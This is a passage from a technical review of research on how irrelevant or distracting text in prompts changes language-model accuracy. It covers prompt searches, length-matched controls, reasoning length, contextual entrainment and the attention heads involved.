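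Removing all meaning from the task makes it easier to isolate the effect of the number of rules. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) describes a test that gives the model a stream of random nouns and a list of replacement rules, such as changing one noun to another wherever it appears. The experimenter can add rules without changing the subject matter, and a program can check every replacement. However, every rule applies to the text, so the test measures the effect of adding relevant rules. To measure the effect of irrelevant ones, an experimenter could add replacements for words that never appear.

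### A search for irrelevant prompts that raise scores

Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Prompts*, searched for irrelevant system prompts that improve accuracy. For each benchmark, Qwen3.5-27B wrote 24 prompts that were supposed to avoid the subject of the questions and any advice about being precise or checking the work. A filter rejected prompts containing barred words, which for math included "equation", "number" and "calculate". The researchers scored the remaining prompts on training questions, kept the best five and had Qwen3.5-27B write 24 variations of them. They did this for three rounds, so each search covered about 96 prompts. They then chose the prompt that scored best on validation questions and measured its accuracy on a separate test set.

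In the winning GSM8K prompt for Qwen3.5-27B, the model plays an archivist who burns a scroll until one symbol remains. The model must use few words and end with a line containing "Final answer:" and that symbol.

The researchers tested four models on seven benchmarks: GSM8K, MMLU-Pro, GPQA, harder math problems (MATH500), medical exam questions (MedQA), elementary science questions (OpenBookQA) and murder mysteries (MuSR). They compared the winners with seven general-purpose prompts and with PromptWizard, an optimizer that writes prompts about the task itself. These are the averages over the seven benchmarks:

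| Model | "Think step by step" | Best general-purpose prompt | PromptWizard | Winning prompt for each benchmark | One winning prompt for all benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 43.8% | 43.8% | 39.6% | 42.7% | 41.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 35.9% | 37.9% | 34.1% | 37.7% | 34.3% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 49.4% | 49.4% | 58.1% | 57.8% | 53.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 59.8% | 60.1% | 68.0% | 73.2% | 73.3% |

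With Qwen3.5-27B, the winning prompts scored more than 13 points higher than "think step by step" and about five points higher than PromptWizard. With the smallest model, they did no better than step-by-step prompting. The results include no score without a system prompt, so they don't show whether the winning prompts raised the models' scores or the other prompts lowered them.

The second possibility is plausible because the software cut off every reply at 256 tokens, which is very little for a model told to reason step by step. (The MMLU-Pro setup in the *LFM2 Technical Report* allows 8,192.) With "think step by step", Qwen3.5-27B scored only 33.3% on GPQA, although Rodionov and colleagues measured 85.1% for it on the GPQA Diamond subset. Many of the winning prompts call for short replies. The one that Qwen3.5-27B used for all benchmarks instructs the model to remove every introduction,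 explanation and justification. A model that follows it is much more likely to reach its answer within 256 tokens.

The results for individual benchmarks mostly fit this explanation. Compared with step-by-step prompting, the winning prompts raised Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy from 41.9% to 67.1% on MMLU-Pro and from 33.3% to 54.4% on GPQA, where questions can take a lot of working out. On the much easier OpenBookQA, the scores were 95.8% and 95.7%. The winning MATH500 prompt is an exception, because it tells the model to describe a scribe's quill, ink and candle, which should use up tokens, but it still scored 46.0%, compared with 33.0% for step-by-step prompting. Repeating the experiment with a higher token limit would show how much of the gain comes from length.

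The researchers also searched for prompts made up mostly of meaningless strings such as "b9#yk-w3". With the best of these, Qwen3.5-27B scored 55.2% on GPQA, about the same as with the story prompt and well above the 41.1% it scored with the best general-purpose prompt, so the story wasn't necessary. However, these prompts also contained a few plain instructions, including "No extra text" and a request for the option letter, and those instructions may explain the high score.

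Most prompts failed on other benchmarks, probably because of differences in answer format. OLMo-3-7B scored 89.7% on GSM8K with the prompt found for GSM8K, 84.8% with the one found for MATH500, and only 14.2% with the one found for MedQA, a multiple-choice test. If the MedQA prompt ends by asking for an option letter, as the winning prompts for other multiple-choice tests do, the model may have answered GSM8K's arithmetic problems with letters.

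### Selected prompts and typical prompts

A prompt can describe a task without using any words connected with it. The winning GPQA prompt for Qwen3.5-27B is about four tiles, only one of which fits an empty slot, and asks for the letter of that tile. It has the structure of a multiple-choice question. By the removal test, the glaze on the tiles is irrelevant, but the requests for a brief reply and a single letter apply to the task and may help the model finish it, so the prompt is better described as mixed context. Batorski and colleagues found that their prompts were about as dissimilar to the task descriptions as random text was, but their measure compares overall meaning and could easily miss a metaphor like this one.

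In their other searches, metaphors were much better at getting models to choose the first option than at getting them to answer with prime numbers. One search aimed to make models choose option A whatever the question. A winning prompt describes a cave in which only the first breath is visible, and applies this to the first option offered. On GPQA, the winning prompts made Qwen3.5-27B choose A 99.7% of the time, compared with 92.2% for a direct order to pick the first answer. Another search aimed to make every GSM8K answer a prime number, and its winning prompts described a single object that cannot be split. Only 15.4% of the model's answers were prime, compared with 65.7% under a direct order.

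Even if a winning prompt were irrelevant, its effect would be weak evidence about irrelevant prompts in general. Suppose the true effects of such prompts are normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 3 points. The best of 96 would then raise accuracy by about 7.5 points, and the worst of twelve would lower it by about 5. Two researchers drawing from this same distribution would reach opposite conclusions if one searched for the best prompt and decided that irrelevant text helps, while the other looked for the worst name and decided that it does harm.

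Batorski and colleagues tested on fresh questions, so a prompt could not look good only because it was lucky on the questions used to choose it. The winning prompt is still not a typical candidate, and they do not report the average over all the candidates. Someone who adds one unrelated rule to a system prompt, without searching for the best one, should expect a result close to that average.

### Unrelated instructions in search

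*Your Prompt Should Do More* (Myntti, Kanerva and colleagues, 2026) reports on the whole range of instructions tried, as well as the best ones. The study tested embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that a search program can find passages with a similar meaning. Many of these models accept an instruction before the query, such as an instruction to retrieve a translation. The researchers tried about 50 instructions with eight models on two tasks, matching science questions with their answers and matching sentences with their translations. Some instructions suited the task, some belonged to other tasks, and one was a meaningless string of letters ("asdfjkl qpwoeiru zxcvbnm").

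On the science questions, relevant instructions took between one and four of the top seven places, depending on the model. The set appears to have included seven relevant instructions out of 47, so a random ranking would put about one of them in the top seven. For one of the best models, the random keystrokes were among the top instructions. Relevant instructions still scored significantly higher overall for seven of the eight models, and for all eight on translations. They were therefore more likely to score well, but many unrelated instructions did just as well.

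The researchers measured how much each instruction changed the query's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it. In most models, the instructions that changed it least scored best, so random keystrokes may do well because they change little. Models can also do well on these benchmarks while ignoring the instruction. On the science task, the search program chooses only among answers, so a model can find the right one by matching meaning, even if it ignores an instruction to look for answers. When the researchers added paraphrases of the questions to the collection, models failed to follow even simple instructions, because a question is closer in meaning to its paraphrase than to its answer. Training with such paraphrases substantially improved the results.

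## Separating relevance from length

Putting the page of customer-service rules above the clip question makes the prompt about 18 times longer. If accuracy then falls, the rules may have misled the model, or the model may do worse on long prompts regardless of what they contain.

### Four controls

Researchers separate the two effects with four kinds of prompt:

- Repeated text: the prompt contains the question or the instructions twice, so it is longer but has no new information.
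- Blank space: spaces fill the place where the irrelevant text would go.
- Masked tokens: the filler keeps its place in the sequence, but software blocks the model's attention to it.
- Relevant text of equal length: a useful page replaces the irrelevant one.

Repeating a prompt can raise scores, so it isn't a neutral way to add length. Each word in the second copy can draw on the whole question, including the words that come after it. In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) repeated the whole prompt for seven models of the GPT-4o generation and asked them not to reason. Accuracy rose significantly in 47 of 70 combinations of model and benchmark and fell significantly in none. Padding the prompt with periods to the same length didn't help, so the gain came from the repeated text rather than the added length. *PARTREP* (2026) reports mixed results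 for Qwen2.5-3B, with repetition raising its average accuracy by more than 1.6 points but lowering its scores on MMLU and MMLU-Pro. If a score stays the same after repetition, a loss from length may have canceled a gain from the second copy.

In *Same Task, More Tokens*, Levy, Jacoby and Goldberg (2024) found that all five models they tested became less accurate when the prompt was made longer using only relevant text. They asked true-or-false questions that depended on two paragraphs, and repeated those paragraphs until the prompt reached 3,000 tokens. Those models are now old, and later experiments used prompts ten times as long.

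### Essays, spaces and masked tokens

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, split each problem into the evidence and the question and put filler between them. For the clip problem, the sales in April and May would come first, then thousands of tokens of filler, then the question of how many clips Natalia sold altogether. They used GSM8K, MMLU, the HumanEval programming problems, and a task that involved adding up three variables from a list of 50.

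The first filler was a collection of essays. The researchers separately asked the models to copy out the evidence and the question word for word, to check that they could still find the evidence. With about 30,000 tokens in the prompt, Llama-3.1-8B copied both perfectly for 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems, but even on those problems its accuracy was 24.2% lower than without the essays.

Essays might still distract a model, so the researchers replaced them with spaces. With 30,000 spaces, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B still lost at least 7 points on every task, and Llama lost 48 on adding variables. Moving the evidence next to the question, with all the spaces in front, still left losses of up to 20 points. Finally, the researchers masked the filler in these two open models. They could not do this in the closed models, which they tested only with spaces. The table gives the change in accuracy, in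 points, with 30,000 tokens of filler:

| Task | Llama-3.1-8B, masked | Mistral-7B, masked | GPT-4o, spaces | Gemini 2.0, spaces | Claude Sonnet, spaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding variables | −50.0 | −34.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | |
| GSM8K | −19.6 | −15.1 | −7.0 | +6.2 | −6.0 |
| MMLU | −21.1 | −11.8 | −1.0 | −3.9 | −67.6 |
| HumanEval | −50.0 | −7.9 | −3.1 | −1.8 | |

(Two of Claude's cells are empty because the paper prints identical figures for both tasks, which is probably a copying error.)

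The closed models mostly lost little accuracy. The exception was Claude on MMLU, where accuracy fell to 14.6%. This is well below chance, which suggests missing or unreadable answers.

Llama lost 19.4 points on HumanEval with visible spaces and 50.0 with masked tokens. This is odd because masking should have reduced the loss if it only removed a distraction.

### Whether the filler is neutral

Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, argues that masking itself harms performance. A model tracks each token's position, so when 30,000 tokens are masked, the question sits 30,000 positions after the evidence with nothing visible between them. Gaps like this did not occur in the model's training.

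Liu tested this with a simple search task, in which the prompt contains a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" and ends by asking for the code. With 32,000 tokens of visible neutral text (random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence), Qwen2.5-1.5B found the code 96% to 99% of the time, but with the same text masked, it found the code only 48% to 54% of the time. The lower accuracy with masking is therefore not due to length, at least in this task.

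Blank space can do harm too. These are Qwen2.5-1.5B's scores on MMLU with about 4,000 tokens of filler:

| Filler | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 59.1% |
| Visible neutral text | 57.5% |
| The neutral text, masked | 53.9% |
| Spaces | 36.0% |

Padding the prompt with spaces lowers the score by 23 points, while padding it with neutral text lowers it by less than two. Much of the loss that Du and colleagues attribute to length may therefore come from unusual input. But Liu did not test visible neutral text on MMLU beyond 4,000 tokens, so length itself may still lower scores at 30,000.

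Length may also matter more when a model has to calculate. *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models* (2026) reports that a model found a fact worded like the question among up to 1,500 filler sentences. When the task also required working out a relative time, accuracy fell from 78% to 65%. With 100 questions per condition, that drop is barely larger than chance would explain if the conditions used separate questions. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang found with pseudo-words that neutral text can also change individual answers while barely changing the average.

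### The same length with different passages

Replacing passages instead of adding them keeps the length fixed without artificial filler. *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading* (Repantis, Gawde and colleagues, 2026) tested two small, older models on questions accompanied by 20 short passages, one of which contained the answer. In the first condition, the other 19 were the passages that a search program ranked as most similar to the question. In the second, 15 of those 19 were replaced with passages that the program ranked much lower.

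With only the answer passage, Phi-2 gave the exact answer 52.5% of the time. Adding the 19 similar passages reduced this to 24.5%, and replacing 15 of them raised it to 30.5%. Content therefore explains at least 6 of the 28 points lost, with a 95% interval of 1 to 11. The other 22 points could come from length or from the four similar passages that remained. With longer passages, the replacement did not increase exact answers for the other model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, so the result depends on the prompt.

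Length and content can also interact. Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, filled 128,000-token prompts with passages and varied the share that were on the question's subject but lacked the answer. Much of the performance loss came from raising this share from zero to 10%. In one setting, that increase caused 58% of the total loss for Qwen2.5-7B.

The researchers then removed passages from 131,000-token prompts, as a filter in a search product would. One filter removed on-topic passages and the other removed random ones. As the prompts shrank to 47,000 tokens, both filters raised accuracy by nearly the same amount, so the gain came from the shorter prompt. Their effects differed only near 27,000 tokens, when on-topic passages made up 3% of the distractors in one prompt and 97% in the other. A developer who tests only the first filter could credit it with recognizing harmful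 passages when removing passages at random would have worked about as well.

### Longer instructions or better ones

The same confusion can arise when added text helps. Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, tested Qwen3-4B on BFCL, a benchmark that checks whether a model calls the right software tools. They wrote a stronger system prompt with four added instructions for conversations of several turns. The first two tell the model to stop once it has met the request, and to check each tool's description and required fields. Since the stronger prompt was about twice as long as the default, the researchers also tested the default prompt written out twice:

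| System prompt | Average input length | Score on multi-turn tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 228 tokens | 22.9% |
| Default, repeated | 452 tokens | 23.6% |
| Stronger, first two instructions | 302 tokens | 36.0% |
| Stronger, all four instructions | 448 tokens | 37.5% |

Each score comes from a single run, and the researchers had found that multi-turn scores vary by up to about 3% between runs. The 0.7-point gain from repetition and the 1.5-point difference between the two stronger prompts both fall within that range, so neither is evidence of an effect. The stronger prompts' gain of 13 points or more over the default is much too large to be noise. In repeated runs, the default prompt averaged 22.7% and the full stronger prompt 37.2%.

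This rules out length as the explanation but doesn't show which part of the content helped. The stronger prompt also changes the format the model must use for tool calls and drops a rule against including any other text. A prompt with the new format and none of the added advice would separate these effects. The researchers also didn't test irrelevant instructions of the same length, such as a page of refund rules, so the experiment doesn't show whether those would have been as harmless as the second copy.

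### Shorter reasoning on the same problems

Added text can also change how long a model reasons, which gives it an indirect way to lower the score. Rodionov and colleagues also counted the reasoning tokens in their tests with 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare, an earlier unrelated problem, or two problems at once. The table gives the change in accuracy on 400 olympiad problems, in points, followed by the change in reasoning length per problem:

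| Model | After Shakespeare | After another problem | Two problems at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | −9.8, −51% | −4.5, −18% | −9.8, −28% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | −6.7, −43% | −7.5, −40% | −12.1, −30% |
| Gemma 4 31B | −5.7, −32% | −1.7, −19% | −19.9, −39% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | −4.0, −21% | −2.0, +3% | −9.8, −34% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −2.5, −14% | −0.3, −6% | −15.8, −41% |

Accuracy can drop sharply even when the prompt is short. Every model lost at least as much accuracy when given two problems at once as when a problem followed a long passage of Shakespeare.

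After the Shakespeare text, the order of the five models by how much their reasoning shortened matched their order by how much accuracy they lost. This suggests that the shorter reasoning caused the errors, but five models is a small sample, and the other two conditions fit the pattern less well. The largest cut in reasoning was on GPQA Diamond, where Gemini 3 Flash reasoned 74% less after an unrelated problem but lost only 0.9 points of accuracy. Some of the reasoning it normally does on those questions is probably unnecessary.

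Most of the lost reasoning is checking that the model does after it reaches a possible answer. On an easier set of math problems, Qwen3-32B reached its first possible answer 12% sooner when the problem followed text from Shakespeare, but the reasoning after that answer was 36% shorter. In a second test, the model was given nearly finished reasoning with the last 64 tokens removed and wrote 64 new ones. It ended its reasoning within those tokens 21% of the time with no added text and 46% of the time when the prompt contained 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare. The reasoning up to that point was identical, so the added text itself made the model stop sooner.

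Making the models check again recovered some of the lost accuracy. The researchers took the reasoning written after Shakespeare and added a sentence telling the model to check everything again:

| Model | Problem alone | After Shakespeare | Checked again, Shakespeare kept | Checked again, Shakespeare removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7% | 67.0% | 68.3% | 71.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5% | 67.8% | 68.5% | 69.3% |

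Gemma 4 recovered most of its loss, but only after the Shakespeare text was removed. Qwen3.5-27B recovered little with or without the text. Missing checks therefore seem to explain part of the loss, and more of it for some models than for others.

Shorter reasoning is probably one cause of the accuracy losses from irrelevant text, but it can't be the only one. Rodionov and colleagues trained a small model, Olmo-3-7B, on examples that included irrelevant text. After 32,000 tokens of earlier conversation, it reasoned for 2,606 tokens, close to the 2,869 it used on the problem alone, but its accuracy fell from 96.1% to 89.8%. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) tested 38 models on 60 tasks from a graduate economics exam, with and without an irrelevant passage. The passage lowered average accuracy by 11 to 14 points in each group of models, including those with no reasoning mode.

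### What the comparison can claim

When a researcher compares relevant, mixed and irrelevant text of the same length in the same position, with enough repeated runs to rule out noise, any difference between the three scores must come from content. Length may still have lowered all three scores equally. Measuring that effect requires a baseline and a length-matched control, preferably of ordinary visible text. The result also holds only for the length tested. Gao and colleagues would have reached a different conclusion about on-topic passages if they had tested only at 27,000 tokens than if they had tested only at 47,000.

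To separate the effect of relevance from that of length, replacement text has to have the same number of tokens as the original. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) replaced a model's earlier replies with neutral text of the same number of words, but the number of tokens can still differ.

If the lengths differ, extra neutral prompts can still separate the effects. Suppose that a model scores 80% with nothing added, 84% with 200 tokens of relevant text and 78% with 2,000 tokens of irrelevant text. The researcher then finds that neutral text gives 80% at 200 tokens and 79% at 2,000. The gap of six points divides into three parts:

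84 − 78 = (84 − 80) + (80 − 79) + (79 − 78) = 4 + 1 + 1

Relevant content accounts for four points, and the extra length and irrelevant content account for one each, assuming that content has the same effect at both lengths.

Without the neutral prompts, the researcher can claim only that the model scored six points higher with one prompt than with the other. That is enough for a developer choosing between those two prompts, but it doesn't show that irrelevance caused the difference.

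## How irrelevant text interferes inside the model, and what reduces it

Comparing scores can show that irrelevant text changed an answer, but not how. With open models, researchers can investigate how by reading the numbers a model computes at each step, changing some of them and checking whether the answer changes. They have found that irrelevant text makes its own words more likely to appear in the answer and can also weaken the question's influence on it.

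### Attention heads, the residual stream and logits

A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token in the prompt, and each layer in turn adds to those numbers. Researchers call the running total the residual stream.

Each layer consists of an MLP and a set of attention heads. The MLP works on one position at a time and adds information learned in training, such as facts about Germany at the token "Germany". The attention heads carry information between positions. At each position, a head divides its attention among the tokens so far, in shares that add up to 1, and adds a mixture of information from those tokens to the list at that position. Llama-3.1-8B, used in most of these experiments, has 32 layers with 32 heads each, for a total of 1,024.

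At the end, the model converts the list at the last position into a score, called a logit (*z*ᵢ in the temperature formula), for every token that could come next. At a temperature of 1, if the logit of "Berlin" falls by 2.3 and the logit of "Munich" stays the same, "Berlin" becomes about ten times less likely relative to "Munich", because exp(2.3) ≈ 10.

### Words in the prompt become more likely in the answer

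In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu and colleagues named this effect contextual entrainment. When they put the single word "Promotion" before the question about the color of mangoes, the model gave "Promotion" a higher logit as the answer. The same happened in GPT-2 XL and four Llama models, with words from related, unrelated and false statements. Such words usually had a probability between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000 before they were added to the prompt, and adding them could raise it by a factor of 10 to 100. Most would still be unlikely answers, so entrainment alone need not cause an error.

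Researchers already knew that models copy repeated patterns. If "A B" appears in a prompt and "A" comes up again, the model tends to continue with "B". With entrainment, a word that appeared in the prompt becomes more likely even if nothing repeats.

A model can also answer better after text that doesn't contain the answer. Llama-3.1-8B's top continuations of "In Argentina, people speak the language of" included "love" and "football", but they shifted to Spanish when the prompt began with a sentence about Russians speaking Russian. The added sentence showed that the answer should be a language.

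*Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023) suggests that the copying may come from patterns in the training text. Its word counts from English Wikipedia show that the more often a word has already occurred in a passage, the more likely it is to occur again. A model that learns to predict such text does better if it favors words that have already appeared in the passage.

To find the heads responsible, Niu and colleagues trained a switch for each head in Llama-3.1-8B, looking for the smallest set whose removal made the correct word more likely than the distracting one. For questions about capital cities, they found 36 heads. Without added text, the distracting city ranked about 1,757th on average among possible next tokens. The added text moved it up to about 38th, and switching off the 36 heads moved it back down to about 1,290th. The correct capital ranked first throughout,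 so the heads affected how strongly the model copied the distracting city but not which answer it ranked first.

Other kinds of question gave different sets of heads, from 30 for questions about national languages to 110 for questions about which company makes a product. Niu and colleagues concluded that the heads are specific to each kind of question. Zheng and Shi (2026), in *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions*, found more overlap. They searched for heads in the same model using 19 kinds of question, then switched off 80 heads at a time. Switching off heads found by searching all the kinds together worked about as well as switching off heads found for the kind being tested. Both more than reversed the advantage the distracting word had gained. Switching off heads that rarely turned up in separate searches recovered only 8% of the loss. One set of heads may therefore work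 for many kinds of question, although heads found using the same or a similar kind still worked better than heads found using an unrelated one.

### Larger models and whole sentences

Two studies from 2026 disagree about whether larger models copy less. Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, measured the rise in a distracting word's logit in two families of older models with up to 13 billion parameters. They fitted the rise to the formula

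*E*(*N*) = *a* · *N*^*b*

where *N* is the number of parameters. A negative *b* means that larger models copy less. In the Cerebras-GPT family, the results were:

| Added text | Rise at 111 million parameters | Rise at 13 billion parameters | *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 9.69 | 2.30 | −0.33 |
| Related | 7.06 | 3.90 | −0.13 |
| Random word | 0.82 | 1.97 | +0.22 |

For irrelevant sentences *b* was +0.09, so the rise was about 1.5 times as large in the biggest model as in the smallest. The researchers suggest that larger models are better both at copying and at rejecting claims that conflict with what they learned in training. A random word makes no claim to reject, so only the copying grows with model size. They did not test this explanation directly.

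Liu and Chu (2026), in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models*, tested whole sentences instead of single words, in 26 mostly newer models. One prompt puts "Paris is part of France." before a question asking which country Tokyo is in. They calculated how much the added sentence raised the probability that the model would repeat it as its answer. Across six models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, the logarithm of the probability rose by an average of 2.02 per token, making each token about 7.5 times as likely.

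On this measure, larger models usually copied less. For opinion statements in the Qwen3 family, the score fell from 3.91 at 0.6 billion parameters to 3.35 at 32 billion. For false statements, copying rose slightly with size, the opposite of the result for single words. The two studies used different models as well as different measures, so neither supports a general rule about size.

Liu and Chu also found that putting a true statement about another place or thing before the question lowered the accuracy of the base version of Llama-3.1-8B from 79.4% to 44.7%. The accuracy of the version trained to follow instructions fell only from 79.2% to 73.0%. Zhang and colleagues found that further training made models less stable when pseudo-words came before a question. The two findings seem to conflict, but Zhang and colleagues tracked individual questions rather than average accuracy, and the text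 they added was very different.

### What happens to "Berlin"

In *The Intrusion Pathway* (November 2026), Kukreja and colleagues went on to study the correct answer as well as the distracting word. They put different texts before "The capital of Germany is" and recorded the change in the logit of "Berlin". The last column gives this as a change in the odds of "Berlin" against a word whose logit stays the same.

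| Text placed first | Class | Change in logit | Odds of "Berlin" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Germany's capital city is Berlin." | Golden | +4.8 | 120 times higher |
| "The capital of France is Paris." | Related | +1.8 | 6 times higher |
| "Calculator." | Random | −0.2 | 1.2 times lower |
| "Computers are useful." | Irrelevant | −1.1 | 3 times lower |
| "Computers perform mathematical simulations efficiently." | Irrelevant | −2.3 | 10 times lower |
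| "The capital of Germany is Munich." | Counterfactual | −2.6 | 13 times lower |

In this example, which is not typical, a sentence about computers interferes with the correct answer nearly as much as a false statement about the capital. Averaged over many facts, a short irrelevant text lowered the correct answer's logit by 1.45 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.38 in GPT-2 XL, but raised it by 0.52 in Qwen2.5-7B. A paragraph from Wikipedia lowered it in all five models tested, by 0.48 to 1.88.

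Contextual entrainment can't fully explain these results, because the logit of "Berlin" fell. Making "computers" more likely would lower the probability of "Berlin", since probabilities add up to 1, but it wouldn't change the logit of "Berlin".

With the extra sentence in the prompt, the MLPs still added as much information about Germany at the word "Germany" as they did without it. The attention heads that pick out answers of the right type, such as a city, gave unrelated text only about 1% of their attention, compared with 19% to 27% for a correct answer stated in the prompt. The loss therefore did not come mainly from missing information about Germany or from these heads attending to the unrelated text.

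### Intrusion heads

To find where the support for "Berlin" was lost, the researchers gave every head a score:

score = average of *a* × max(0, *c*₀ − *c*₁)

Here *a* is the share of the head's attention that goes to the irrelevant text, and *c*₀ and *c*₁ are the head's direct contributions to the correct answer's logit without and with that text. Suppose a head contributes 0.5 to "Berlin" on the bare question and 0.2 with the sentence about computers added, and gives that sentence 40% of its attention. Its score for this question is 0.4 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 0.12. A head that gives no attention to the sentence scores zero, however much its contribution changes. Kukreja and colleagues call the heads with the highest scores intrusion heads.

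They then split these heads' output into a part from the irrelevant text and a part from everything else. The effect was clearest in GPT-2 XL, where 20 selected heads together contributed 2.95 less to the correct answer after a short irrelevant text. Of that drop, 2.86 came from a smaller contribution by the question's words and only 0.04 from the irrelevant text itself. The heads did add content related to "computers", but that content barely reduced their support for "Berlin".

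Limited attention explains some of this. In GPT-2 XL, the heads moved about 25% of their attention to the irrelevant text, and 9 of those 25 percentage points came from the words that state what the question asks for. In Llama-3.1-8B, the heads moved 9 points, but 8 of them came from a marker at the start of the prompt that contains no part of the question. Something else must explain why the question contributed less in that model.

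Some of the loss may not depend on what the irrelevant text is about. When the researchers compared it with neutral filler of the same length, the model still copied words from the irrelevant text, but the difference in support for the correct answer was much smaller. Filler evidently weakens that support too, and length-matched controls reveal the same problem in benchmark scores.

Intrusion heads also explain only part of the interference. The researchers kept the irrelevant text in the prompt but replaced the output of 20 intrusion heads with those heads' output on the bare question. After a short irrelevant text, this recovered 93% of the lost logit in GPT-2 XL but only 24% in Llama-3.1-8B.

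In Llama-3.1-8B, none of the 20 highest-scoring intrusion heads is among the 36 entrainment heads that Niu and colleagues found for capital cities. A random 20 heads would include fewer than one of those 36 on average, so the lack of overlap shows only that the two groups are not the same, as expected if copying and loss of support are partly separate.

### Masking ten heads

To test whether blocking a few heads could prevent much of the damage, the researchers chose about ten intrusion heads (roughly 1% of the total) in each of four base models with about 7 billion parameters. They left out heads that also help the model find useful answers in the prompt. They then stopped the chosen heads from attending to the added text at the position where the model writes its next token. Across GSM-IC, GSM-DC, HotpotQA (questions that need facts from two Wikipedia passages) and PubMedQA (questions about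 medical research), this mask recovered an average of 57% of the accuracy lost to the distractors.

For comparison, they replaced the whole residual stream at that position, late in the model, with its value from the same question without distractors. This recovered 97.6%. They call it an oracle because it needs the clean prompt, which could simply be given to the model instead. The late replacement helps explain the high figure. In Llama-3.1-8B, it came at layer 30 of 32, when the next token is nearly determined, so it mostly copies in the answer from the clean run.

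The average for the mask hides uneven results. These are Llama-3.1-8B's scores on HotpotQA, where it got 68% right without distractors:

| Irrelevant paragraphs added | No change to the model | Ten heads masked | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 44% | 44% | 66% |
| 6 | 22% | 56% | 60% |
| 8 | 18% | 47% | 62% |

The mask had no effect with four extra paragraphs but a large effect with six. On PubMedQA, it lowered Pythia-6.9B's accuracy from 66% to 57% in a case where the extra abstract had helped. The paper gives two figures for the mask's average recovery on PubMedQA, 63% and 45%. Using the lower figure would reduce the overall average recovery from 57% to about 52%.

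This method works less well when the prompt mixes irrelevant and useful text. When an irrelevant text was followed by a sentence stating the answer, masking both lowered the probability of the correct answer in three of the five models. The mask cannot distinguish the useful part from the irrelevant part, so someone has to identify the irrelevant part first.

Liu and Chu tried the same kind of remedy on entrainment heads. Switching off 2% to 4% of the heads roughly halved the copying of sentences. It raised average accuracy with a distracting sentence from 60.7% to 64.5%, but lowered accuracy on the bare questions by 2.3 points. With the distracting sentence, the instruction-trained version of Llama-3.1-8B improved from 77.7% to 82.2%, close to the 82.8% on the bare questions, while the base version of Gemma-2-9B improved only from 7.8% to 9.3%.

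All of these masks require access to the model's internal computation, which APIs for closed models don't provide. The researchers found the heads using short prompts with one-word answers, and they tested the masks on small open models. Kukreja and colleagues tried the oracle on models of up to 72 billion parameters and it also recovered the lost accuracy, but this doesn't show that a ten-head mask would work at that size.

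### Why copying doesn't explain the effect of made-up words

The pseudo-words in Zhang and colleagues' experiment almost never occur in a question or its answer. If copying were the only effect, the model would become slightly more likely to write a pseudo-word, and the probabilities of all the real answers would fall in the same proportion. Suppose option B has a probability of 60% and option C has 30%. If pseudo-words take up a tenth of the total, B falls to 54% and C to 27%, so B is still twice as likely. The answer can change from B to C only if something affects the two options differently. Copying also can't easily explain why pseudo-words corrected some wrong answers. Zhang and colleagues also conclude that copying alone does not account for their results.

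Weaker support from the question is a more plausible explanation, since it does not depend on shared words. A small loss of support could change a close decision in either direction. But this link is still a guess, because the experiments on intrusion heads used sentences, paragraphs and single words, whereas Zhang and colleagues mostly used 10,000 tokens of pseudo-words.

### What system prompts change

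Most of these experiments added facts or random words. Usama and Chang (2026), in *The System Prompt Illusion*, looked at instructions. They gave 17 open models, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, the same 100 questions under 20 short system prompts and with no system prompt, and compared the residual stream after each layer. Their measure of similarity is

CKA(*X*, *Y*) = ‖*Y*ᵀ*X*‖² / (‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ · ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖)

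*X* and *Y* are tables of the model's numbers with and without the system prompt, with one row per token and with each column's average subtracted. The vertical bars stand for the overall size of a table. A result of 1 means that the tokens relate to one another in the same way in both cases. The researchers counted a layer as changed if its average fell below 0.95. These are the averages for the 14 smaller models:

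| Type of system prompt | Share of layers changed |
|---|---|
| Persona | 50% |
| Output format | 45% |
| Restriction to a subject | 26% |
| Safety rules | 7% |
| Minimal instruction | 5% |

Length doesn't explain the order, because the safety prompts averaged 15 tokens and the personas 14. The order seems to depend on how far each instruction takes the model from its usual way of writing. The Shakespearean actor persona changed 61% of layers and the kindergarten teacher persona 36%. The share of layers changed also varied by model, averaging 20% across all the prompts in Qwen-2.5-72B and 64% in Llama-3.1-70B.

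A simple classifier could identify from any layer which type of system prompt the model had received, with an average accuracy of 98%. The safety rules therefore left a trace in every layer, even though they barely changed how the model represented the question.

The changed layers affected the output. For coding questions, the researchers replaced the values in the five most-changed layers with those from the run without a system prompt. In 16 of the 17 models, this altered the amount of code in the reply more than replacing the values in the five least-changed layers. Models with more changed layers also varied their wording more between system prompts.

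However, the study measured wording, not accuracy. A persona that changes half the layers may alter only the style of a correct answer, while a refund rule might change very few and still cause an error. The result does suggest that personas can affect answers to questions unrelated to the role partly because they change much of the processing that determines both the content and the style of the reply.

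### Telling the model what to ignore

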